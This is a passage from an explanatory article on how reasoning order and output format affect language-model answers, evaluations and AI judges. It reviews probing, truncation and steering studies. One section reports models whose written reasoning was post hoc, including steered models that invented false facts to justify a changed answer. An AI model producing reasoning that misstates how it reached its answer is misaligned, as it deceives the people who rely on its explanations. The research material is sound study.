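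Different hypotheses can also hold for different parts of one reply. A model may compute a total in the steps it writes out and then copy it into the answer field. The second call in two-pass generation depends on this kind of copying.

### Why some answers need written steps

An argument from the design of language models explains why written reasoning might be necessary for some problems:

1. Each token goes through the same fixed number of layers. A layer can do many operations side by side, but it needs the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do one after another.
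2. Some tasks need more operations in sequence than the layers allow.
3. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only through the token that the model writes. Later forward passes can also read the internal states of earlier tokens, but each layer reads only what lower layers produced, so this doesn't lengthen the sequence.
4. On such tasks, the model therefore has to write down intermediate results. Otherwise it can only guess, or rely on a shortcut or a memorised answer.

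The transformer, the standard design for language models, limits both depth and the route back to the bottom layer. It is uncertain, though, whether the tasks people give to models need more sequential operations than the layers allow.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, supports this. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve at every input length. As the input gets longer, the circuits may get wider (at a polynomial rate) but not deeper. Their gates can count how many of their inputs are on and compare the total with a threshold. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that these circuits can closely approximate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. A single forward pass therefore can't solve a problem outside TC0 at every input length.

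If standard conjectures hold, one such problem is deciding whether two points in a network are connected. The flight questions that Zhang and colleagues used to study snowballing are small examples of this problem.

More exact arithmetic would not remove the limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves that it holds even at numerical precision far beyond what is practical. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), fixed-depth transformers that write no working can solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others. Writing out steps can remove this limit because each written token in effect adds another circuit, which can use the results of the earlier ones.

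However, the TC0 result concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it leaves open how much a model with a fixed number of layers can compute when input length is limited. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* and found that such a model can compute a surprising amount, because it can often combine steps in pairs. For example, to find the result of 16 updates to a record, it can merge them into eight, then four, then two, then one. That takes four rounds, and 1,024 updates would take only ten.

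By their calculation, 32 layers are enough to tell whether two points are connected in a network of up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for up to 2.1 billion. The flight questions list only 12 flights, so a 32-layer transformer with the right weights could answer them in one pass. The TC0 result alone therefore can't explain why GPT-4 got most of them wrong. Training may not have produced those weights, in which case the errors reflect what the model learned rather than a limit of its design.

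*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that uninformative tokens before an answer can raise accuracy in many recent models. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that such tokens let a model do more work in parallel but no more in sequence, so the finding doesn't contradict the argument.

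### Does the argument hold for real models?

If sequential steps are the difficulty, answer-only accuracy should fall as problems get longer, and reasoning-first accuracy should hold up. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on three open models. Answer-only replies to maths problems could have at most 32 or 64 tokens, and reasoning-first replies could have 2,048. These are the results for Qwen2.5 32B, in percent. The number of steps is the number of calculations in GSM8K's model solutions and the number of equations in those of MATH:

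| Steps | GSM8K, answer-only | GSM8K, reasoning-first | MATH, answer-only | MATH, reasoning-first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

The argument predicts this pattern, although only 14 GSM8K problems had seven or more steps. Across the three models, reasoning before answering added 54 to 68 points on the two maths tests, but only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The gains on GSM8K were about as large when the names and numbers in the problems changed, so memorised answers can't explain them.

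Kurtulush also predicted that reasoning would lower accuracy on MMLU and ARC, but it did not. Models already scored 82% to 95% on ARC without reasoning, possibly because the questions were in their training data, so the ARC results are weak evidence of how deep the computation has to be.

The study doesn't show that the models hit a proven limit. The theorem behind its predictions guarantees failure only for prompts with more than about 10^(10^34) tokens. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and for any fixed number of steps, some fixed number of layers is enough. Reasoning-first replies also use far more computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of that extra computation from the benefit of writing down intermediate results.

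Longer problems are also harder because they contain more facts to keep apart. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, tested this directly on Jev, a commercial model that reads a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in one forward pass, without writing anything. In one test, Jev read a log in which many users join and leave projects. It never made a mistake when asked what one user did on a particular day, but it was right only 61% of the time when asked which projects that user belonged to after 16 updates.

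Further tests suggest that Jev had trouble keeping one user's updates apart from similar records, rather than reaching a limit on sequential steps. With the other users' entries deleted, Jev answered every question correctly, so one pass was enough to combine 16 updates. Yang and colleagues then put the user's entries together at the end of the log, which brought accuracy to 64%. Replacing the other users' entries with essay text of the same length raised it to 99%. A smaller model, Kev-4B, reached only 67% even with the other entries deleted, so it did have trouble combining the updates.

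Jev could not write out any reasoning, and asking it to think step by step left its score at 61%. Instructions can still shift answers slightly without written reasoning, as the experiments on explaining afterwards showed.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 738 realistic decisions, such as applying a company policy to a case. They used Qwen3.8-27B to measure how much reasoning each decision needed. Jev got 97.5% right on decisions that Qwen could also answer in one pass, and 74% on those that Qwen could not. Jev's accuracy fell from 99% on decisions that took Qwen fewer than 250 thinking tokens to 50% on those that took more than 4,000.

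The paper concludes that Jev can't make decisions that a language model can make only by writing out steps. This is too strong, since Jev got 68 of the 92 decisions of this kind right, though it may have guessed some of them. The results support a weaker version of the serial argument, in which written steps help with long problems partly by giving the model more operations in sequence and probably also by separating the relevant facts from similar ones nearby.

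### Answers available before the reasoning

Some answers don't need the written reasoning, even when the model provides it. In an early test of this, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer is the same with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning may be post hoc.

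The results varied widely across eight tasks. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, where the model already scored 82% to 96% without it. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and raised accuracy there from 28% to 43%.

Reasoning that strongly influenced the answer did not always improve accuracy much. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but it influenced the answer more than on any other task except AQuA. It must have turned right answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. Xie's experiment on the same test had a similar result.

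Truncation only shows what a model answers when it has to stop early. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside the model before it had written anything. They gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models four kinds of yes/no question:

- Does a sentence about history contain an anachronism?
- Does a conclusion follow from some premises?
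- Is an action socially acceptable?
- Is a sentence about sport plausible?

The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a linear probe read the model's internal state at the colon. The probe came from a simple calculation on 500 training questions:

```
direction = average state before "yes" answers - average state before "no" answers
score     = cosine similarity between the state for a new question and the direction
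```

A high score predicts that the model will eventually answer "yes". Cox and colleagues measured the quality of these predictions with AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

They also took 50 correct replies for each model and task and changed the reasoning. In one version, they replaced it with "...". In the other, they made small edits so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The last two columns of the table show how often the model's answer changed:

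| Model and task | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, reasoning-first | AUC of probe | Changed, reasoning removed | Changed, reasoning falsified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B, anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B, logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B, social | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B, sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
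| Qwen2.5 7B, anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 | 6% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, logic | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, social | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sport | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 | 10% | 42% |

Cox and colleagues call an answer that the model has computed before reasoning a pre-committed answer. Their evidence for these is good on the anachronism and social questions, where the probe was nearly perfect and removing the reasoning changed almost nothing. The probe did worst on logic, where reasoning helped most overall. This fits the serial argument, because the model can't contain an answer it hasn't computed yet.

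"Committed" is too strong a word for the anachronism questions, though. All five models changed more than half of their answers to these questions when given falsified reasoning. They had an answer early and could do without the reasoning, but they often changed that answer when the reasoning supported a different one. The falsified text never stated an answer, so the models must have used its content rather than just copied a conclusion.

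To test whether the early state affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's internal state as it wrote, a technique called steering. This changed answers more often than equally large changes in random directions did. Some models then wrote false statements that supported the new answer. For example, one model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence as plausible.

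The steering experiment is weaker evidence than the probe and the removal test. It changed the state at every token, including the final answer, so it could have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning was intact because it invented facts to support the new answer. But in a random sample of 200 steered replies that they reclassified, the reasoning had originally been labelled both false and illogical in 108 replies, and false but logical in 47. Steering also had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason at length, and the probe worked less well on it for every task except anachronisms.

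In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with reasoning models. They predicted whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. Whether to use a tool may be clear from the request alone, so these results are weak evidence about problems that require a calculation.

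Probes can also mislead when they read a model's state partway through its reasoning. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B invented puzzles with several candidate answers, and the model solved most of the puzzles by reasoning through them. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the next candidate it would mention was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to predict its final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The second probe was at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote its conclusion and reached 85.7% one token before. A successful probe may therefore detect only the word the model is about to write.

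This is less of a problem for the experiment by Cox and colleagues, because their models were about to start reasoning rather than name an answer. Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where a probe could often predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option. The difference may be because the puzzles need several steps while many MMLU questions need only recall, but the two experiments also used different models and probes.

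### When the text already states an answer

Researchers also test a model's reasoning by damaging part of it, giving it back to the model and asking for the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a confound in these tests. In GSM8K and similar datasets, the reasoning ends with a line such as "The answer is 24", so damaging the last steps also damages the stated answer. If accuracy falls most when the last steps are damaged, that doesn't by itself show that the important computation happens there.

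Garcia removed only that line and repeated the test. These are the scores of Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, in percent:

| Damaged part of the reasoning | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| First third | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Middle third | 97.0 | 89.7 |
| Last third | 21.0 | 92.0 |

Damaging the last third lowered accuracy by 76 points when the answer line was there and by 4 when it wasn't. The 4-point figure is imprecise because it comes from only 18 questions out of 300 that went from right to wrong and six that went the other way. The conclusion that the last steps matter most still clearly depended on the answer line.

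The result was less clear for the larger Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence cut its accuracy from 60.6% to 27.3% even with the reasoning undamaged, which suggests that it had been copying many of its answers. On the 76 questions it got right in both formats, the drop in accuracy from damaging the last third of the reasoning shrank from 97 points to 11.

Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy was:

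| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Correct reasoning** | 100% | 40% |
| **Wrong reasoning** | 95% | 2% |

The answer line had much more influence than the reasoning. But when the line was wrong, correct reasoning still raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model was not only copying the line.

Larger models were generally less likely to follow a wrong line after correct reasoning. Qwen2.5 3B followed it 63% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 100% (ignoring stray minus signs), but Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it 30% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B only 1%. These figures exaggerate the trend because the two smallest models saw a more forceful version of the wrong line. When all models saw the same version, Qwen2.5 followed it 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The newer Qwen3 models still followed it often, 73%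 of the time at 8 billion parameters and 48% at 14 billion.

Position also mattered. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a heading above the question, Qwen2.5 7B followed it only 2% of the time. The model may give more weight to recent text, complete a familiar pattern, or take the stated answer as the one the user wants repeated. Instruction training can't be the main cause, because a version of the model without it followed the wrong line 90% of the time.

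Jev made a comparable mistake in the study by Yang and colleagues. When the log came with an outdated summary of the user's projects, Jev chose the outdated list in 61% to 100% of the cases where that list was an option, although the log contradicted it.

These experiments show how a model reads finished reasoning. To find out when a model reaches an answer while writing, Garcia stopped two Qwen2.5 models after each step of their own reasoning on GSM8K and asked for the answer. After one step, each model was right 2% of the time. With complete reasoning, the 3B model was right 56% of the time and the 7B model 49%. By this measure, they had reached only 3.5% and 4.1% of their correct answers, respectively, after the first step.

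Those shares are probably too low. Garcia's 7B model answered 1.5% of the questions correctly before any reasoning, but Kurtulush got 23.1% from the same model on the same test by asking for a direct answer. Stopping the model partway through a solution may have lowered its accuracy. Even so, the 3B model's accuracy rose gradually as it wrote more, to 14% after two steps and 27% after three, as expected if the model computes the answer in those steps. In normal use, then, the last line repeats a result that the model computed earlier in the text.

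Garcia proposes three checks for any study that damages reasoning to find out which parts matter:

1. Confirm that the model does significantly better with the reasoning than with the question alone. If it doesn't, it may not be using the reasoning.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer, and treat a fixed position as a possible confound.
3. Damage the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

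When the reasoning ends with an answer line, the researcher should repeat the test without that line. On 60 invented problems whose reasoning never states the answer, damaging the first third of the reasoning cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while damaging the last third cut it only to 70%. The first third contained the quantities that the later steps needed.

### What changed and unchanged answers show

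If repeated runs rule out noise, a flip shows that the order or format mattered on that question. It doesn't show where the model computed the answer. A format request can change the answer by changing the prompt, leaving less room for working, or affecting how software reads the reply, and all three can produce the same flip.

An unchanged answer shows even less, because a model may be able to reach it in two ways. Most people can give 12 × 12 from memory and can also work it out, so taking away their paper doesn't change the answer, but they might still use the paper if they had it. On the anachronism questions, removing the reasoning changed 2% of Gemma 2 9B's answers, while falsifying it changed 70%. A researcher who had only removed the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use it.

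Both routes can also be in the text. In Garcia's test without the answer line, Qwen2.5 3B scored 96% with the reasoning and 6% without it, yet damaging any one third of the reasoning lowered its score by at most 6 points. The model needed the reasoning as a whole but could make up for damage to any single third.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time in 16 models. Kimi-K2.5 gained 94 points on GSM8K from reasoning, but deleting a sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The gain is probably inflated. Without reasoning, Kimi also scored 3% on classifying reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would give about 50%, so most of its answers must have been missing or unreadable. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a better example. It gained 55 points, and deleting a sentence changed its answer about 4% of the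 time.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the steps in such cases are interchangeable, but redundant steps would produce the same results. If one sentence says that the overtime comes to $60 and the next adds $60 to $400, deleting the first removes no information the model needs. If a later sentence states the total, the model can copy it, and few deletions will change the answer.

Removing the reasoning tests whether the model needs it, and falsifying it tests whether the model uses it when present. On the sport questions, Gemma 2 9B changed about half of its answers in both tests, so it often needed the reasoning and also followed it. On the social questions, it changed no answers without the reasoning and 18% when the reasoning was false, so it seems to have relied mostly on an early answer. Qwen2.5 1.5B changed 32% of its answers to the sport questions without the reasoning but only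 16% when the reasoning was false. With 50 questions per test, that is a difference of eight answers. It may be noise, or the model may have needed some text before its answer without depending much on its content.

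## How to design evaluations that allow for format and order

A model can have several correct scores on the same questions. GPT-4o scored between 17% and 59% on Fan's hard maths problems, depending on the JSON schema. Testers first need to decide what they want to know, because that determines which score matters.

To measure the best a model can do, a tester should let it reason first in free text, with hidden thinking on and a generous token limit, and extract the answer in a second call. To predict how a product will perform, the tester should copy the product's prompt, schema, decoder settings and token limit, and mark a reply as a failure if the software can't use it.

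Some testers want to know what a model can answer without written reasoning, either because a product needs instant answers or because they study what one forward pass can compute. They need to ask for only the answer, turn off hidden thinking, and check that the output has no reasoning before the answer, because a model may write some despite the instruction.

A prompt that doesn't fit the target can produce a meaningless score. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, Huang and Liu (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on 65 maths problems under six conditions, limiting each reply to 32 tokens. When the instruction allowed the model to continue its derivation, none of the 390 replies contained a valid final answer. When the instruction was to give only the answer on a single line, all 390 replies had the right format and software could read 389 of them. Under the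 first instruction, the model would have scored 0% however good it was at maths.

### Crossing order with format

An experiment that aims to separate the two effects should test every combination of them. The smallest such design has four conditions:

| | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning-first** | A | B |
| **Answer-first** | C | D |

To separate the effects of format and order, an evaluation can test four conditions: plain text with reasoning first (A), JSON with reasoning first (B), plain text with the answer first (C), and JSON with the answer first (D). The score lost to the JSON format is A minus B when the model reasons first and C minus D when it answers first. The score lost by answering first in plain text is A minus C. Comparing only A with D mixes the two effects, as happened in the study by Tam and colleagues when JSON mode put the answer field first. Repeating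 the JSON conditions with the same prompts plus constrained decoding separates the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of constraining the decoder.

Condition D is necessary because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the two separate effects. Huang and Liu found such a difference in a crossed experiment on a different question. They took 198 problems on which Qwen had run out of tokens before answering, and asked it again for just the answer. Some requests included its unfinished draft, a list of candidate answers, or both. Accuracy was 9.1% with the question alone, 33.8% with the draft, 46.5% with the candidates and 59.6% with both, whereas adding the separate gains would have predicted 71%.

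The rest of the procedure deals with the faults that made earlier studies hard to interpret:

1. Match the prompts, so that every condition explains the task equally well and asks for the same content.
2. Fix the order of the fields in the schema, and log the order in which they appear in the replies.
3. Record the token limit, whether hidden thinking was on and how many tokens it used on each question, since some models skip it on easy ones.
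4. Count the truncated replies in each condition and keep them in the total.
5. Read a sample of replies from each condition by hand and compare them with what the parser extracted.
6. Report the flips in both directions as well as the averages, and run one condition twice to see how many flips occur when nothing has changed.

Truncated replies can hide a lot of ability. In Huang and Liu's experiment, giving the model its own unfinished draft nearly quadrupled its accuracy. A tester who wants to measure ability should therefore raise the limit on reply length until few replies reach it.

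To check the parser, 100 replies per condition is a reasonable start. If the true error rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so a clean sample suggests a lower rate. Even a 3% error rate matters if it affects only one format, because it could account for most of a five-point format tax. Huang and Liu ran an automated audit of 201 replies without a readable answer and found that three did state a conclusion, in notation the parser didn't support. They left these out of the main analysis, and including them changed the benefit of the draft only from 13.1 to 13.4 points.

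Their flip counts show losses that the averages don't. When the model already had the candidates, the draft corrected 39 answers but made 13 correct answers wrong.

### Separating format errors from wrong answers

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, tested four models with 15 formats. These included answering with an option's letter or its text, and marking the answer with bold type or quotation marks. They distinguish a strict score, which counts only answers that are both right and in the required format, from an estimate of how often the model was right regardless of format:

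```
valid share    = replies in the required format / all replies
strict score   = replies that are right and in the required format / all replies
adjusted score = strict score / valid share
```

For ChatGPT on MMLU, without step-by-step reasoning, the results in percent were:

| Required answer | Valid share | Strict score | Adjusted score | Possible range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Option's letter | 96.56 | 66.20 | 68.55 | 66.2–69.6 |
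| Option's text | 23.17 | 12.71 | 54.85 | 12.7–89.5 |

The strict scores differ by 53 points and the adjusted scores by 14. The adjustment assumes that replies in the wrong format were correct as often as the others. If they were, most of the apparent loss came from replies in the wrong format. The last column drops that assumption and gives the true score if all of those replies were wrong and if all were correct. When the model answered with the option's text, this range is so wide that it could have done better than with letters.

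Do and colleagues give a condition for trusting an adjusted score. For n questions, a margin of error e and a standard deviation s among the scores of the valid replies, it requires:

```
valid share ≥ 1 / (1 + n × (e / (v × s))²)
```

Here v is a statistical constant close to 2. With 200 questions, a margin of five points and an accuracy of 50% (s = 0.5), at least 66% of replies must be valid.

The condition accounts only for random error, because it treats the valid replies as a random sample. ChatGPT's score of 54.85% meets the condition, although it is based on only a quarter of the replies. If a model breaks the format more often on hard questions, its adjusted score will be too high however many questions the test has. In the extreme case, when Mistral 7B had to put its answers in triple quotation marks, only 0.03% of its replies were valid, but all of those were right, so its adjusted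 score was 100%. The condition doesn't rule out such a score, because when every valid reply is right, s is zero and so is the required share.

The paper's best-known result mixes up the two kinds of score. The paper reports that fine-tuning cut the variance of ChatGPT's MMLU scores across seven ways of marking the answer from 235.33 to 0.71. Only the published strict scores give 235.33. With the adjusted scores, the variance before fine-tuning was about 61, a standard deviation of about 8 points rather than 15. Much of the variance that fine-tuning removed therefore came from failures to follow the format.

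Testers should always publish both the valid share and the strict score. The strict score is the right measure for a product. When measuring ability, recovering answers from badly formatted replies is better than adjusting for them, and reducing the number of such replies is better still. For example, adding five solved examples to the prompt raised ChatGPT's average valid share across the seven formats from 73% to 85%.

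### How many questions a comparison needs

The number of questions depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, d, and on the share of questions that flip in either direction, f. For McNemar's test, a standard approximation is:

```
n = (1.96 × √f + 0.84 × √(f - d²))² / d²
```

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. Suppose 10% of questions go from right to wrong in JSON and 5% go the other way, so that f is 0.15 and d is 0.05:

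```
n = (1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.384)² / 0.0025
  ≈ 1.17 / 0.0025
  ≈ 470
```

The number rises quickly for smaller differences or noisier models:

| Difference | Questions that flip | Questions needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 15% | about 115 |
| 5 points | 15% | about 470 |
| 5 points | 25% | about 780 |
| 3 points | 15% | about 1,300 |

Many experiments on format use too few questions to reliably detect a five-point loss in accuracy. Lee and colleagues used the Diamond subset of the science test GPQA, which has 198 questions. If a change in format switches 15% of answers between right and wrong, a test of that size would detect a five-point loss only about 44% of the time. A set of 100 problems would detect it about a quarter of the time.

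Each additional comparison raises the number of questions needed, because running more tests makes a false positive more likely. Huang and Liu use the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Their result of 39 flips against 13 has an uncorrected p-value of 0.0004. It stayed at 0.0004 in their main analysis, where it was the larger of two p-values, but rose to 0.0025 in a later set of six comparisons, where it was the smallest. A tester who compares four formats with free text should plan for about 670 questions instead of 470 to detect a five-point loss even at the strictest of the four thresholds.

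### AI judges

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers. The judge can give its score before or after its reasons, and current practice varies. In *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), the judge gives four scores and then a short rationale, so that the rationale can't influence the scores. In a template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives a step-by-step analysis and then the score.

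Early experiments didn't settle whether explaining first helps a model judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, found that ChatGPT judged text quality slightly less well when it gave reasons first. Its reasons were so similar from one text to the next that they obscured the differences between the texts.

Later that year, Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's ratings with those of people. This table shows the correlations, averaged over four qualities such as coherence:

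| Material | Score only | No restriction | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News summaries | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Asking for reasons before the score did best on average, but Chiang and Lee did not find it significantly better than asking for the score first. Asking for reasons after the score also helped, though those reasons could not have influenced the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating picks one that is easier to explain. A simpler explanation is that the "score only" restriction itself seems to have lowered the quality of the ratings. Without it (second column), ChatGPT still mostly replied with just a number, yet its ratings on dialogue improved as much as when it was asked for reasons afterwards. The restriction could also explain Sin and colleagues'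 results.

The order of the output fields can also shift a model's scores overall. In *LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024), four GPT models rated the problems in 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (none) to 10 (severe). One version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 3.26 when the JSON put the "score" field before the "reasons" field, and 5.34 when the reasons came first. A newer version hardly changed, averaging 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first. There were no human ratings, so the experiment can't show which order was more accurate. With the older version, a developer who flags every dialogue that scores 5 or more would get very different results from the two orders.

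More recent tests have given conflicting results on whether judges should explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that normally explained first became less consistent when they had to give a verdict with no rationale. That result doesn't cover judges that give a verdict and then explain it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested all three arrangements. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria, and the researchers used the verdicts to train smaller models. Giving the verdict first produced the best of these models, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings, including all eight with the Qwen judge but four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Many of the differences were no larger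 than the variation between training runs. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. The verdict-first prompt also asked for a "brief" justification, which the critique-first prompt did not, so the prompts differed in more than order.

Verdict-first judges were the most accurate in five of eight settings, where accuracy means agreement with a majority vote of three stronger models. They were also more lenient than critique-first judges, recognising more of the criteria that an answer met and fewer of those it failed. Leniency alone can raise accuracy. Suppose answers meet 80 of 100 criteria. A judge that merely becomes readier to say yes might get eight more of those 80 right and two more of the other 20 wrong, which raises its accuracy by six percentage points. A test of judges should therefore report both how often they reject criteria that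 were met and how often they accept criteria that were not.

The judge was harsher when it gave its reasons first, both in this study and, for most models, in the 2024 one. Looking for reasons may turn up faults that a quick verdict overlooks, or it may make a judge overrate small ones. The only way to find out which is happening is to compare the judge's ratings with careful human ratings.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as judges of plans in which an AI agent lists the software tools it would use. It measures how closely the judge's scores match those a program gives the same plans. When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B, a structured prompt raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a "free-form" one. When QwQ-32B judged plans by SmolLM3 3B, the structured prompt raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones but lowered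 it by 0.8 on hard ones.

The paper presents this as an effect of output format, but both prompts ask for JSON, with each score before a one-sentence justification, so the result can't show whether JSON helps. The prompts differ in their instructions, so the result is good evidence that a rubric matters. The structured prompt defines each score and tells the judge to ignore the values in a plan, as the program does. Some of the gain probably came from giving the judge the rules of the program whose scores it had to match.

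Verma and colleagues also turned QwQ-32B's hidden thinking on and off. Because the score comes first in the JSON, the judge wrote no reasoning before the score when thinking was off. Agreement changed by at most 0.3 points across 24 comparisons, so this judge apparently needed little reasoning to apply the rubric.

Neither order, verdict first or explanation first, has proved better for judges in general. A developer can test both on a few hundred answers that people have scored, choose one, and use it for every system under comparison. The developer also needs to count unreadable verdicts, because leaving them out of the averages, as *AutoSec-RAN* does, would favour a system whose worst answers happened to produce them.

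### Cost and the flattering format

Testing many formats requires many replies. Crossing three orders with plain text, requested JSON and enforced JSON gives nine conditions, or 4,230 replies per model at 470 questions per condition. Most evaluations don't need all nine. A company that has settled on a schema can test that schema and one free-form baseline, and try other variants on a small pilot set.

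The more serious objection is that testing in many formats lets testers choose which result to report. A company could publish its own model's best score beside a rival's score in a standard format. Suppose no format is really better than another, but the model's answers to 15% of 470 questions change at random between right and wrong from any one format to another. The best of nine scores will then be about 1.9 points above the average of the nine by luck alone. If some formats do suit the model better, the gap will be larger.

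Fixing the formats in advance removes most of this freedom. Huang and Liu wrote down their two main comparisons before running them and labeled the others as later additions. They kept this plan in a local document that outsiders can't check, so a dated public plan would be stronger. Testers can still search for a good format as long as they use separate development questions, as Huang and Liu did when choosing the wording of the final instruction.

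A format chosen in advance may still suit one model better than another. Giving every model the same schema is right if a product will use that schema, but in a comparison of ability it could penalise a model for a weakness that a different prompt would avoid. It is fairer to test each model with the same short list of formats on the development questions, then report its score on the test questions in the format that worked best for that model.
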